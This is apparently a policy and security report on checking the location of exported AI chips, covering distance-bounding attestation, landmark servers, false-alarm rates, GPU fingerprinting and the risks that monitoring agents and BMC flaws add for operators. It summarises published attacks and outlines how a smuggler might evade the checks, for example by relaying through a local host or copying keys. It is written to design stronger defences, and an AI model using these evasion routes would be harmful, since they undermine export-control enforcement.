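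NVIDIA's documented attestation uses one request and one signed response, so a distance-bounding protocol would need new firmware. In IAPS's design document, the host's processor handles the exchange on the GPU's behalf but may only relay messages the GPU has signed. That restriction has to cover the 20 timed pings too, because if the processor answers them itself, they show the processor's location rather than the GPU's. The document notes that products that put the processor and GPU close together limit the distance between them.

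### Experiments on real GPUs

Supporters of location checks often cite a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100. CAIS Action Fund mentions working prototypes, and Transformer adds that the landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centers. None of these accounts gives the number of landmark servers, the number of timed replies or the error size. The demonstration is some evidence that the basic exchange works, but it can't support a particular precision, such as the roughly 50 miles (80 kilometres) that CAIS Action Fund claims for the method.

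For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, two researchers rented several GPUs and tested whether reply times agreed with the providers' claims about where they were. In one run, a machine supposedly in Sofia measured its own delay to 30 landmarks around the world. The smallest circle calculated from these delays had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The researchers also tested 11 false locations, and the measurements ruled out nine of them. They did not rule out Reykjavik, and they ruled out New York only because it was about 3,200 kilometres outside a circle.

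For a B200, a Blackwell chip, they reversed the direction of measurement and used many more landmarks. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, to time replies from the machine. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, the researchers discarded one because its reported time was impossibly short for its registered location. Times from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. For a V100, an older NVIDIA chip, the limit was 270 kilometres because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

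The 44-kilometre figure comes from fitting a position to all the measurements. The strict bound on distance is larger. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 kilometres at the speed of light in fibre, or about 118 kilometres at its speed in a vacuum. Both limits are many times smaller than the distance from Johor to China, so either one rules out a location in China.

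But the machine's host, rather than its GPU, answered the timed messages. The B200 server ignored ordinary pings, so the researchers timed its response on an open network port, which the host's software handles. They identified the GPU separately, from tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory, and argue that a stand-in elsewhere couldn't reproduce that pattern. A stand-in may not need to reproduce it, because the landmarks don't time the memory test. It could answer on the network port in Johor and forward the test to a GPU in Shenzhen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the location of a GPU whose operator is cheating, though it is good evidence about how well network timing measures distance.

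The direction of the measurement affects security as well as precision. In the Sofia run, the clock was on the rented machine. An operator who controls that machine can falsify the measured time, even reporting one that is impossibly short. A location check should therefore always keep the clock on the landmark server.

Research on locating computers in general has produced similar precision. IAPS's design document cites errors of under 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, and comparable results in the United States with 450. Brass and Aarne give errors of 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and the number of landmarks nearby.

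### Where to put landmark servers

A landmark server has to be close enough for GPUs at their declared locations to answer in time, but far enough from any forbidden territory that GPUs there can't. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* derives a time limit from the distance to the nearest border, then calculates how near the landmark must be for ordinary internet traffic to meet that limit. Its example assumes 0.03 milliseconds of delay per kilometre travelled, six times the delay of light in fibre. With a round-trip limit of six milliseconds, the landmark can be at most 100 kilometres from the chip.

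The table applies the same assumption to three places. Each time limit is based on the speed of light in a vacuum, and each distance is measured from the landmark to forbidden territory.

| Landmark server in | Place to exclude | Distance between them | Time limit | Greatest distance to an honest GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | About 220 km |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 ms | About 67 km |
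| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.67 ms | About 11 km |

A server in Singapore easily covers Johor but might not cover Kuala Lumpur. In Gdansk, the landmark would practically have to be in the same part of the city as the data center. The assumed delay is too high for well-connected places. Between Tokyo and Osaka, for example, Brass and Aarne's figures give about 0.012 milliseconds per kilometre, so a real landmark could often cover two or three times the distance in the last column.

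Straight-line distance is a poor guide to delay on some routes. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. An engineer should test the actual connection from Johor before choosing a landmark. IAPS's design document recommends data centers with direct links to the operator's internet provider, because large private networks can add delay.

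Estimates of how many landmarks the world needs have grown. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen would be enough, at $2,000 to $6,500 a year each after an initial cost of $1,500 to $3,000. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which accounts for the annual cost that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Taiwan and South Korea need many landmarks, while regions far from any forbidden territory need only a few. BIS could start by renting servers in one or two countries where smuggling is common.

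BIS should also confirm each landmark's position itself, since one of the 169 RIPE Atlas devices was apparently not where its owner had registered it. According to a study cited by Brass and Aarne, an attacker who controls a third of the landmarks can move a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres. For Johor, a sensible minimum would be two landmark servers in Singapore hosted by different companies, and a GPU should have to pass the distance check with both.

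### IP addresses and satellite positioning

An operator can disguise its public IP address with a proxy. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another place, can do the same. Network records can still help an investigator. In the Sofia run, the machine's address belonged to a Bulgarian provider, which resolved the doubt about Reykjavik. Relying on the address was reasonable there because the provider had no particular motive to lie, but a smuggler would arrange for the address to match the claimed location.

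Satellite positioning is far more precise and almost as easy to fake. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments detected nothing wrong. Newer signals, such as the signed ones that Europe's Galileo satellites can send, are harder to forge. IAPS's design document suggests using these near borders, with antennas that the data centers would install. But an operator might record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another. An antenna's reading also shows only where the antenna is, so BIS would need other proof that the GPUs were in the building below it.

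| Method | What it locates | Usual precision | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The point where traffic reaches the internet | Often the right country | Use a proxy |
| Satellite signals | An antenna | 3 to 100 m | Broadcast false signals or move the antenna |
| Mobile masts and wifi | A radio receiver | 50 to 500 m | Imitate the masts or networks |
| Timed replies from the host | The computer that answers | 10 to 1,000 km | Put a different computer in Johor |
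| Timed replies from the GPU | The GPU, if its key is secret | 10 to 1,000 km | Copy the key or take over a landmark |

For Johor, satellite signals and mobile masts offer accuracy that BIS doesn't need and can't trust.

### False alarms

Suppose BIS checks 100,000 GPUs every day, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers, and 0.1 per cent of honest GPUs fail the check. That is 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If each took two hours to investigate, BIS would need 25 investigators working only on false alarms every day.

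Most of these alarms would be false if smuggling were rare. If one eight-GPU server were in Shenzhen, BIS would get about 108 alarms a day, of which only 7 per cent would be real. If 400 GPUs were there, 80 per cent of the alarms would be real.

The obvious remedy is to retry before raising an alarm. If failures were independent, the chance that an honest GPU would fail twice in a row would be 0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or one in a million. BIS would then see one false alarm every ten days, or one about every 27 years if it required three failures in a row.

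Real failures aren't independent. A congested line or a damaged cable affects every attempt until somebody fixes it. Suppose that a tenth of the failures have a cause that lasts all day, while the rest come from brief delays that strike at random:

| Failures required on the same day | False alarms a day, all independent | False alarms a day, one in ten lasting all day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
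| 2 | 0.1 | About 10 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | About 10 |

The second attempt removes nearly all the brief failures, and further attempts remove almost nothing more. Taking the fastest of 20 pings has the same limit, because all 20 finish within seconds and usually follow the same route.

Repeated attempts help a GPU pass more when they are made under different conditions. BIS could spread them over different hours and days, as IAPS's design document recommends, and use landmark servers that reach Johor by different cables. The 14-day period suggested for Johor already provides much of this variety, because a GPU has to pass only once in that time. Extra attempts don't help a smuggler if BIS bases the limit on the speed of light, since every reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. If BIS used a curve of typical speeds instead, each attempt would give the smuggler another chance to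 pass with an unusually fast reply.

Failures also occur together across a site. The 10,000 GPUs in Johor may share one line to the internet, so a failure rate of 0.1 per cent could mean ten failures every day, or none for almost three years and then 10,000 at once. BIS would easily recognise the second pattern as a network problem, but an operator could also create it on purpose by overloading its own line. AI Frontiers points out that an implausibly large range of possible locations can be a warning of tampering. To tell tampering from ordinary congestion, BIS could have a landmark server time replies from other machines in Johor at the same moment. If those replies are slow too, the cause is probably a regional fault. If only the operator's site is slow, BIS should ask the operator to fix the line and send an inspector if the delay continues.

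## Checking whether a signed reply comes from the right GPU

If a reply reaches Singapore within ten milliseconds, the device that sent it is far from China, but BIS still has to confirm that it is one of the 10,000 GPUs and not, for example, a laptop with a copied key.

### Four conditions for trusting a reply

BIS can apply the distance bound to a particular GPU only if all four conditions in the table hold.

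| Condition | Example of a failure | What BIS wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the GPU has its key | The operator copies the key to a laptop in Johor | The GPU is in Johor |
| The GPU's firmware is honest | The operator exploits a flaw to make the firmware reveal the timed answers early | The answers came from inside the GPU |
| BIS's list of GPUs is correct | BIS removes a GPU that the operator falsely reported as dead | No working GPU is missing |
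| The signature is tied to the timed exchange | A computer in Johor answers quickly, and a GPU in Shenzhen signs afterwards | The GPU is as close as the computer |

O'Gara and colleagues single out the method's need for private keys that the chips' owners cannot read, and they list how to achieve this as an open research question.

Attestation measures firmware only when it loads. If the operator later exploits a flaw in genuine firmware, the measurements will still match the expected values.

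The list can also fail if it identifies GPUs only by serial number and somebody steals the NVIDIA key used to certify new devices. The thief could issue a valid certificate that pairs a listed serial number with a key of their own, and a laptop holding that key would pass. BIS can prevent this by recording each GPU's permanent public key from NVIDIA's manufacturing records and rejecting any other key.

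A distance-bounding protocol inside the GPU's protected firmware would tie the signature to the timed exchange.

### TEE.fail and the keys it extracted

The best-known recent attack on attestation is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed in October 2025. It breaks trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which server processors hide a tenant's data from the operator. The researchers placed a small device between a processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns in the traffic revealed secrets.

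*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 using second-hand parts, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which an operator already has. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes.

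The researchers extracted keys from CPUs and reported none from GPUs. On Intel processors whose security status was fully up to date, they obtained a key that let them sign false attestations. On AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. SecurityWeek correctly reported that attackers could use the extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing, but a reader could easily take this to mean that NVIDIA's own keys had leaked.

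The researchers defeated NVIDIA's protection by taking a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presenting it as their own. Goodin explains that this worked because NVIDIA's reports don't bind a GPU to the virtual machine that uses it. A tenant could therefore believe that a protected GPU was handling private data when the work was running without protection. In terms of the four conditions, the GPU's key stayed secret, but nothing linked its signature to the rest of the exchange.

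TEE.fail doesn't defeat a location check that relies on the GPU's own key, because the attack reads traffic to memory modules that plug into the server board. The GPU's main memory is inside its own package, and the GPU's identity key never leaves the security processor. Borrowing a report wouldn't help the operator in Johor either if the landmark server timed the signature, because the round trip to a GPU in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, however the operator forwarded the signature.

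An operator who extracted an attestation key using TEE.fail could defeat a check that trusts the CPU. For example, an engineer might put a location program in a protected virtual machine and rely on Intel's attestation to show that the program only relays messages and never answers them itself. The operator could use the key to forge that attestation and run any other program instead.

The attack also shows why BIS needs a list of individual devices. One extracted Intel key was enough to forge attestations for any machine, because the services the researchers tested accepted any genuine Intel processor. Among other defences, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only named processors known to be in secure places.

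Their other suggestion is location verification, which is circular for CPUs. A tenant would trust the processor's key because the processor was in a reputable data center, and would know where the processor was because its key had signed a timed reply. To avoid this circularity, somebody has to inspect the site or use a key that the people there can't extract.

### Other attacks on keys and firmware

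Three other papers concern keys or firmware in related chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's server processors, and *GPUBreach* (2026) describes one on NVIDIA GPUs in desktops and workstations. *FAARM* (2025) proposes a defence against MOLE, an earlier attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones.

| Attack | What the researchers broke | Access needed | Equipment |
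|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys on Intel CPUs and a program's keys on AMD CPUs | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | The permanent secret behind an AMD CPU's attestation keys | Ability to run code in outdated firmware | Software only |
| *GPUBreach* | A program's private keys in the GPU's ordinary memory | Ability to run programs on the same GPU | Software only |
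| MOLE | The firmware of a Mali GPU's control processor | Control of the operating system's kernel | Software only |

None of these attacks extracted the identity key of an NVIDIA data-center GPU. This is only mildly reassuring because such a key has become much more valuable to smugglers since governments began to consider location checks, and a smuggler who found a way to extract one would not publish it.

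The AMD result is the most worrying precedent. AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that a processor with old, flawed firmware can't be passed off as an updated one. But the researchers used old firmware to extract the secret from which the processor derives all those keys, which lets an attacker forge reports for any later version. The researchers demonstrated this on EPYC Milan, the first generation with AMD's SEV-SNP protection.

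NVIDIA's GPUs derive their attestation keys in a similar way. If an old version of NVIDIA's firmware had a comparable flaw, it would not be enough for BIS to set a minimum version, because the operator could load the old version once, copy the secret, install the update and then sign as an up-to-date GPU. NVIDIA says it defends against attempts to return a GPU to older software. BIS should ask which old versions each chip will still run, and whether any of them could expose the secret.

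*GPUBreach* describes an attack that recovered an encryption program's full private key from GPU memory in 44 of 1,000 runs, although each key stayed there for less than a millisecond. The attack first changed the contents of the memory using Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. The stolen keys belonged to the encryption program, not to the GPU itself. However, a distance-bounding protocol written as an ordinary GPU program would leave its secret bits in the same kind of memory, so those bits should stay inside the security processor.

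MOLE worked because the protection around the GPU's data assumed the firmware could be trusted. Because of secure boot, the attack doesn't carry over directly to NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. However, Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how an H100 exchanges data with the host. For example, some command metadata travels unencrypted, and a hostile host could reorder or repeat commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. Reordering commands might disrupt a location check, but it wouldn't give the operator the signing key.

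### What the vendors promise

Intel's response to TEE.fail, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this kind. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" because its CPUs' SEV-SNP protection was never meant to cover physical attacks.

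NVIDIA promises somewhat more. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential-computing mode covers, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. One stated goal is that devices placed on the server's data and memory connections "cannot leak data or code". However, NVIDIA leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the CPU makers, who exclude attacks that use such devices, so it can't meet this goal for the whole server by itself.

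The white paper doesn't define "sophisticated". Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Tee and Happel mention laboratory instruments that might extract a GPU's key, focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes. The studies Tee and Happel cite for these tools concern other chips, and show that the attack is plausible but not that anyone has carried it out on an H100 or a B200.

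NVIDIA's statement on TEE.fail, which Goodin quotes, recommended "physical controls in addition to trust controls". This is sensible advice for a bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company, because the company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, and most of its technicians never get an hour alone with a server. The advice is less useful for verifying the location of GPUs in Johor, where the guards work for the operator being checked.

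### An owner with a laboratory

Vendors usually assume an attacker who gets into a data center briefly and has to leave without anyone noticing. TEE.fail describes a version of its attack device built to fit in a 17-inch briefcase for that kind of attack. An operator attacking its own servers can use larger equipment, take a server apart and spend six months on it. It can also practise on GPUs that have failed in normal use, or buy a few extra and ruin them.

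O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale of three kinds of adversary. A minimally adversarial owner spends little and is very afraid of discovery. A covertly adversarial owner will spend a great deal but still wants to avoid being caught. An openly adversarial owner spends heavily and doesn't care who finds out. An operator hiding 400 GPUs is covertly adversarial, because discovery would end its supply of new ones. An openly adversarial owner doesn't need to copy a key, since it can stop answering.

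The operator's need to avoid discovery gives BIS an advantage that vendors' documents don't consider. To hide a move, the operator needs a working GPU in Shenzhen and that GPU's key in Johor. If extracting the key destroys the GPU, the operator can sign replies only for a GPU that no longer works, which is useless for smuggling. If the attempt destroys the GPU without yielding the key, the GPU stops replying and the operator has to hand it over within the 14-day limit, with the marks of laboratory work on it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest going further and making chips disable themselves or delete their data when someone tampers with them.

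### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

No vendor promises that a GPU's key will stay secure against a well-equipped owner, so some researchers have looked for ways to identify a GPU without relying on a key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences.

Tee and Happel make the processing units of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and record the order in which they arrive. The order differs between chips. It also depends on a seed, a number from the verifier that changes which parts of the chip take part and how long they wait. Before NVIDIA sold a GPU, someone would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark server would send one of those seeds and compare the GPU's answer with the record. It would use each seed only once so that an operator couldn't reuse old answers.

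The experiment used 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). Using the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent (98.5 to 100). In a separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

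At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, each round would misidentify 120 of the 10,000 GPUs in Johor. The real number could well be higher, because each fingerprint could be confused with 9,999 other GPUs, compared with 23 in the study. The accuracy test also always picked the closest recorded GPU, however poor the match. BIS would need to know how often a GPU that isn't on the list would match closely enough to pass, which the study doesn't report.

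The length of each run is a bigger obstacle. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the round trip to Shenzhen adds as little as 17 milliseconds, or 0.6 per cent. An operator could leave a computer in Johor to pass the seed to the GPU in Shenzhen and return the genuine fingerprint, and hide the delay by running the GPU slightly faster than normal. Tee and Happel recognise that unstable run times or overclocking could hide a move. A useful version would probably have to finish in a few milliseconds, and such a short run might not distinguish the chips as well.

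They also haven't shown that fingerprints stay the same after transport or a restart, or at different temperatures. Three checks a week for five years would need 780 seeds, and at eight runs per seed, recording the fingerprints would take about five hours per GPU. The records would have to be kept secret, because anyone who stole them could answer the checks without the GPU.

Fingerprints could be useful sooner in inspections and return requests. If BIS has the GPU in its laboratory, the time a run takes doesn't matter. A matching fingerprint would be evidence that the operator returned the chip on the list and not a substitute. That evidence would be most valuable if BIS suspected that somebody had copied the keys.

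### Topology certificates

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses memory timings as another kind of fingerprint. The researchers turn the timings into a map of the chip and store a short summary with hashes of the data.

The map is very stable. The researchers took 358 maps during six hours of heavy work on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, and the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles. Their evidence that maps distinguish individual chips is much weaker. They compared the RTX 5090 with one RTX PRO 6000, and a classifier assigned all 358 processing units to the correct chip. But these are different products with 170 and 188 units, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting units. The researchers rely on earlier work by others for the claim that two chips of the same model have different maps. BIS needs to tell such chips apart, because the fleet in Johor could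 contain thousands of identical B200s.

The maps are better at identifying a model. A V100 showed one uniform memory area, an H200 showed two groups of 66 units, and a B200 showed two groups of 74, with a delay of about 15 billionths of a second between its two halves. A tenant who paid for a B200 could use this test to detect an older chip, and an inspector could use it to check that a server contains the generation of GPU stated on its label. The sample included only one chip of each model, so nobody knows how often the test would reject a genuine one.

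A stable map is easy to record, a problem for remote checks against smuggling that fingerprints with seeds avoid. An operator could measure a GPU before shipping it and later submit slightly altered copies of the old measurements, unless BIS changed the test unpredictably each time. Timing the memory test wouldn't stop an operator from forwarding it to Shenzhen either, because one full map takes about 2.5 seconds. The researchers accurately describe the certificate as a check on "cooperative hosts".

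### One GPU or thousands

An attacker who targets the keys pays once to find a method and again to use it on each chip. Using it is expensive when it requires laboratory work on the silicon, but costs almost nothing when it exploits a software flaw like the one in AMD's processors.

The table uses invented figures to show the effect. In both cases the attacker spends $5 million finding the method. After that, the laboratory method costs $20,000 per chip and the software method costs $10 per chip.

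| GPUs moved | Cost per GPU, laboratory | Cost per GPU, software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.02 million | $5 million |
| 8 | $645,000 | $625,000 |
| 400 | $32,500 | $12,510 |
| 10,000 | $20,500 | $510 |

Laboratory work costs even a large smuggler about as much per GPU as the GPU itself. It is also slow. If one laboratory finished one chip a week, 400 chips would take nearly eight years, by which time they would be obsolete. Finishing in six months would take about 16 laboratories and enough skilled staff who would keep the work secret. Any ruined chips would add to the cost and to the number of silent GPUs that the operator had to explain.

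A government might pay the $5 million for the method and give it to smugglers, but they would still have to do the work on each chip. Individual keys and a list of devices therefore make large-scale smuggling much harder, if laboratory work is the only way to get the keys.

A software flaw would remove that protection for the whole fleet at once, and so would a leak of secrets from the factory, if the factory kept copies. BIS might notice nothing, because replies signed with all 10,000 keys would still come from Johor. BIS should therefore keep requesting a random selection of GPUs for physical return even when every timed check passes. If 400 GPUs were missing, a sample of 75 would probably still reveal this, however the operator had copied their keys.

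## Judging the risks that location traffic adds to the management channel

Now suppose that all 10,000 of the Johor operator's GPUs are where it says they are, and that it accepts a location check because it wants to keep buying chips. Before the check, its staff monitored the fleet with their own tools and kept the BMCs on an isolated network. With the check, each of the 1,250 servers also runs a program that sends data to NVIDIA every minute, and the GPUs answer timed requests from a landmark server in Singapore.

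A location check can also benefit the operator by revealing theft by its own staff. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two unnamed sources who say Alphabet already tracks its TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft. But Alphabet runs that check itself, while the operator in Johor would have to rely on outside companies and officials, which would expose it to some new risks.

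CAIS Action Fund argues that location traffic adds little risk because a location check would use existing channels and a software update, with "no new hardware vulnerabilities". The claim about hardware is true, but an operator also has to consider what the new software can do, who controls the servers it contacts and what happens to the data.

### New code and new servers

The SolarWinds breach is the best-known example of attackers using monitoring software to get into its users' networks. In September 2019, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the systems on which SolarWinds built its Orion software. Many organisations used Orion to monitor their networks, much as an operator might use Fleet Intelligence to monitor GPUs. In 2020 the intruders hid malicious code in an ordinary Orion update, which SolarWinds signed and distributed.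 Up to about 18,000 customers received the update, and the intruders broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

The malicious code opened a connection from the inside, so a firewall that blocked incoming connections didn't keep the intruders out. The Fleet Intelligence agent also connects outward. Its installer needs root rights, so a malicious update could do almost anything on the host. NVIDIA says the agent is read-only, but a version altered by an intruder might not be.

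Every server in Johor already runs NVIDIA's driver with full privileges, so an intruder who could tamper with NVIDIA's releases could put malicious code in the driver even if no one installed a location check. The agent therefore adds less risk than a program from a company whose software the operator had never used. NVIDIA also publishes the agent's source code, but to benefit from this, the operator would have to review the code, build the program itself and install that copy. Reviewing the source alone would not reveal an attack like the one on SolarWinds, where intruders inserted their code as the company's systems turned the source into a finished program.

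A compulsory agent is also harder to remove in an emergency. When the SolarWinds attack came to light, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off. If the operator in Johor did the same with Fleet Intelligence, its GPUs would stop sending attestation evidence. The 14-day limit suggested earlier would give it some time, but a serious investigation can last longer. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) lists the consequences of refusing to use the service as still unknown. Operators should ask NVIDIA for a written rule that lets them switch the agent off during a security incident.

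The landmark server adds a different risk, because an intruder who took it over could send any message to the software that answers timed requests. The intruder would have little to attack if that software accepted only a 32-byte nonce and returned only a signature, but much more if it accepted many kinds of command.

A distance-bounding protocol would also need new firmware inside the GPU's security processor, next to the identity key. A bug there could be worse than one in the agent, because it might expose the key that tenants rely on for confidential computing. The firmware would make location checks harder to cheat, but it would also add risk for honest operators. It should be as small as possible, and outside experts should examine it before NVIDIA ships it.

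### Channels that can change a server

The risks are greater if the check goes through the BMC, because a BMC has write authority and attackers have already found ways to take it over. In March 2025, the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, firmware that AMI supplies for many server makers' BMCs. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an attacker who can reach an affected BMC over the network can get full administrator access without a password. AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

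The flaw affected the kind of server that might be in Johor. The Hacker News (2025) named HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs, and models from Asus and ASRock Rack. A later Eclypsium video page adds AMD, Arm, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro to the companies whose servers use AMI's firmware.

AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, when there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, the first BMC flaw to appear there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official US record of the flaw, gives 16 July as the deadline for action. An operator that installed the fix only after CISA's warning would have been exposed for at least 106 days after the fix was released.

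There is little public evidence about the damage. CISA's notice mentions "evidence of active exploitation" but doesn't identify any victims. Eclypsium, which sells products that protect firmware, says an attacker could install malware beneath the operating system, destroy hardware by raising its voltage, or trap servers in endless restarts. These are possible consequences rather than reports of a real attack. Still, a BMC administrator's ordinary powers are enough to do serious harm. If the operator in Johor charged $2 per GPU per hour, an intruder who switched off the whole fleet would cost it $480,000 a day in lost rent.

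Two other sets of flaws could let an intruder go further. In September 2025, the security company Binarly disclosed two in Supermicro's BMC firmware, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. A BMC should install only firmware signed by its maker, but these flaws let an attacker who already had administrator access install an altered version. One of them bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released in January for an earlier problem. Altered BMC firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the server's operating system, so the operator could not remove the intruder by wiping the disks. In 2019, Eclypsium had shown that someone who rented a whole server could leave malicious BMC firmware behind for the next customer.

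NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX boards have their own management controller, which sits between the server's BMC and the GPUs. In early 2025, NVIDIA warned that an administrator on the BMC of a Hopper system could exploit CVE-2024-0114 to become an administrator on that controller as well. It scored the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and released an update. On a server with both flaws unpatched, an intruder could therefore have used AMI's flaw to enter the BMC and NVIDIA's to get closer to the GPUs.

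| Case | What it affected | Severity | Outcome | Does it bear on a read-only outbound agent? | Does it bear on a channel with write authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | BMCs from several server makers | 10 out of 10 | Attackers exploited it, but CISA named no victims | Only if malicious software on the host can reach the BMC | Yes |
| Supermicro, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | Supermicro BMCs | Lower than AMI's, because the attacker first needs administrator access | Researchers showed that BMCs would accept altered firmware | No | Yes |
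| NVIDIA HGX, CVE-2024-0114 | The management controller on eight-GPU Hopper boards | 8.1 out of 10 | NVIDIA released an update | No | Yes |
| SolarWinds | Orion monitoring software | No single score | Intruders broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies | Yes | Yes |

The three BMC cases are good reasons to keep a location service off the management network. While that network is isolated, an attacker has to get into it before using any of these flaws. A connection to a server in Singapore would remove that obstacle for all 1,250 machines. If the service also stored BMC passwords, an intruder could log in with them without exploiting a flaw.

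Supporters of location checks can fairly respond that their proposal doesn't require this. Timing a signed reply needs no write authority, and an agent on the host can pass the messages. None of the four flaws in these cases arose from a location check either, and the operator has to fix them whether or not BIS asks for the GPUs' locations.

Even so, the agent isn't completely separate from the BMC. According to Censys, AMI's flaw was in the Redfish Host Interface, which connects the host to the BMC inside the server. Malicious software on the host might therefore be able to reach an unpatched BMC without using the management network. An intruder who altered the Fleet Intelligence agent could perhaps gain control over power and firmware this way, although the agent itself has no such rights. Operators should update their BMCs before installing the agent and disable the internal connection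 if they don't need it.

Updates take time. Owners had to wait for each server maker to adapt the AMI fix, and The Hacker News quotes Eclypsium's warning that installing it requires taking servers out of service. GPUs in those servers cannot answer location checks during the update. If BIS punished every missed reply, operators would have a reason to postpone security updates, so the 14-day limit also protects honest operators who take servers offline to install them.

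### Dependence on NVIDIA's service

An honest operator can also fail a check because of a problem at NVIDIA. Even if BIS times the replies and runs the verifier itself, it still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and for confirming whether certificates have been revoked.

The harm from an outage at NVIDIA depends on how BIS treats a missing result. Suppose each GPU tries once a day and has to pass once in 14 days. A one-day outage would use up one of each GPU's 14 attempts, and a week-long outage would still leave seven. If BIS required a pass every day, a one-day outage would make all 10,000 GPUs appear to be in violation. BIS could easily tell that an outage was the cause, because operators in other countries would fail on the same day, but it should say in advance that such failures don't count.

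NVIDIA's ability to decide who may use the service is a bigger problem than outages. NVIDIA could refuse an operator's login during a payment dispute, or stop supporting an older generation of GPUs. The operator would then be unable to show compliance even though its chips hadn't moved. Some of the operators that depend on the service would also be competitors of NVIDIA's own DGX Cloud.

There is no sign that NVIDIA has misused the service in this way, and operators already depend on the company for drivers, repairs and new chips. But a customer who has a dispute with a supplier can usually keep using what it has bought. If legal compliance requires a login to Fleet Intelligence, a dispute with NVIDIA could leave an operator unable to use its chips legally. BIS should accept signed evidence directly from operators and hear an operator's side before treating a closed account as a failed check.

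### What the records reveal

The location check discloses very little, and much less than the telemetry sent with it. A fast reply to Singapore shows that a GPU is within about 1,000 kilometres of the city, and the operator has already told BIS that the GPU is in Johor.

NVIDIA says the agent collects the exact version of each server's operating system and each GPU's memory use and clock speeds, as well as serial numbers and network addresses. Most of these readings are harmless alone, but in combination they show how many GPUs the operator has (from the serial numbers) and how busy they are (from the memory and clock readings). If the memory of 8,000 GPUs filled up within a few minutes and stayed full for six weeks, NVIDIA could reasonably guess that somebody was training a large model. It could also see when the work stopped and for how long.

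With one set of readings per server per minute, the 1,250 servers would send 1.8 million sets a day. A supplier could use a year of such records to judge which customers urgently need more chips and which have thousands idle, which would help it negotiate prices. An intruder who stole the records would learn which servers run outdated software. These possibilities don't mean that NVIDIA uses the data in these ways. NVIDIA gives a maintenance reason for collecting each item, such as detecting overheating or finding compatibility problems.

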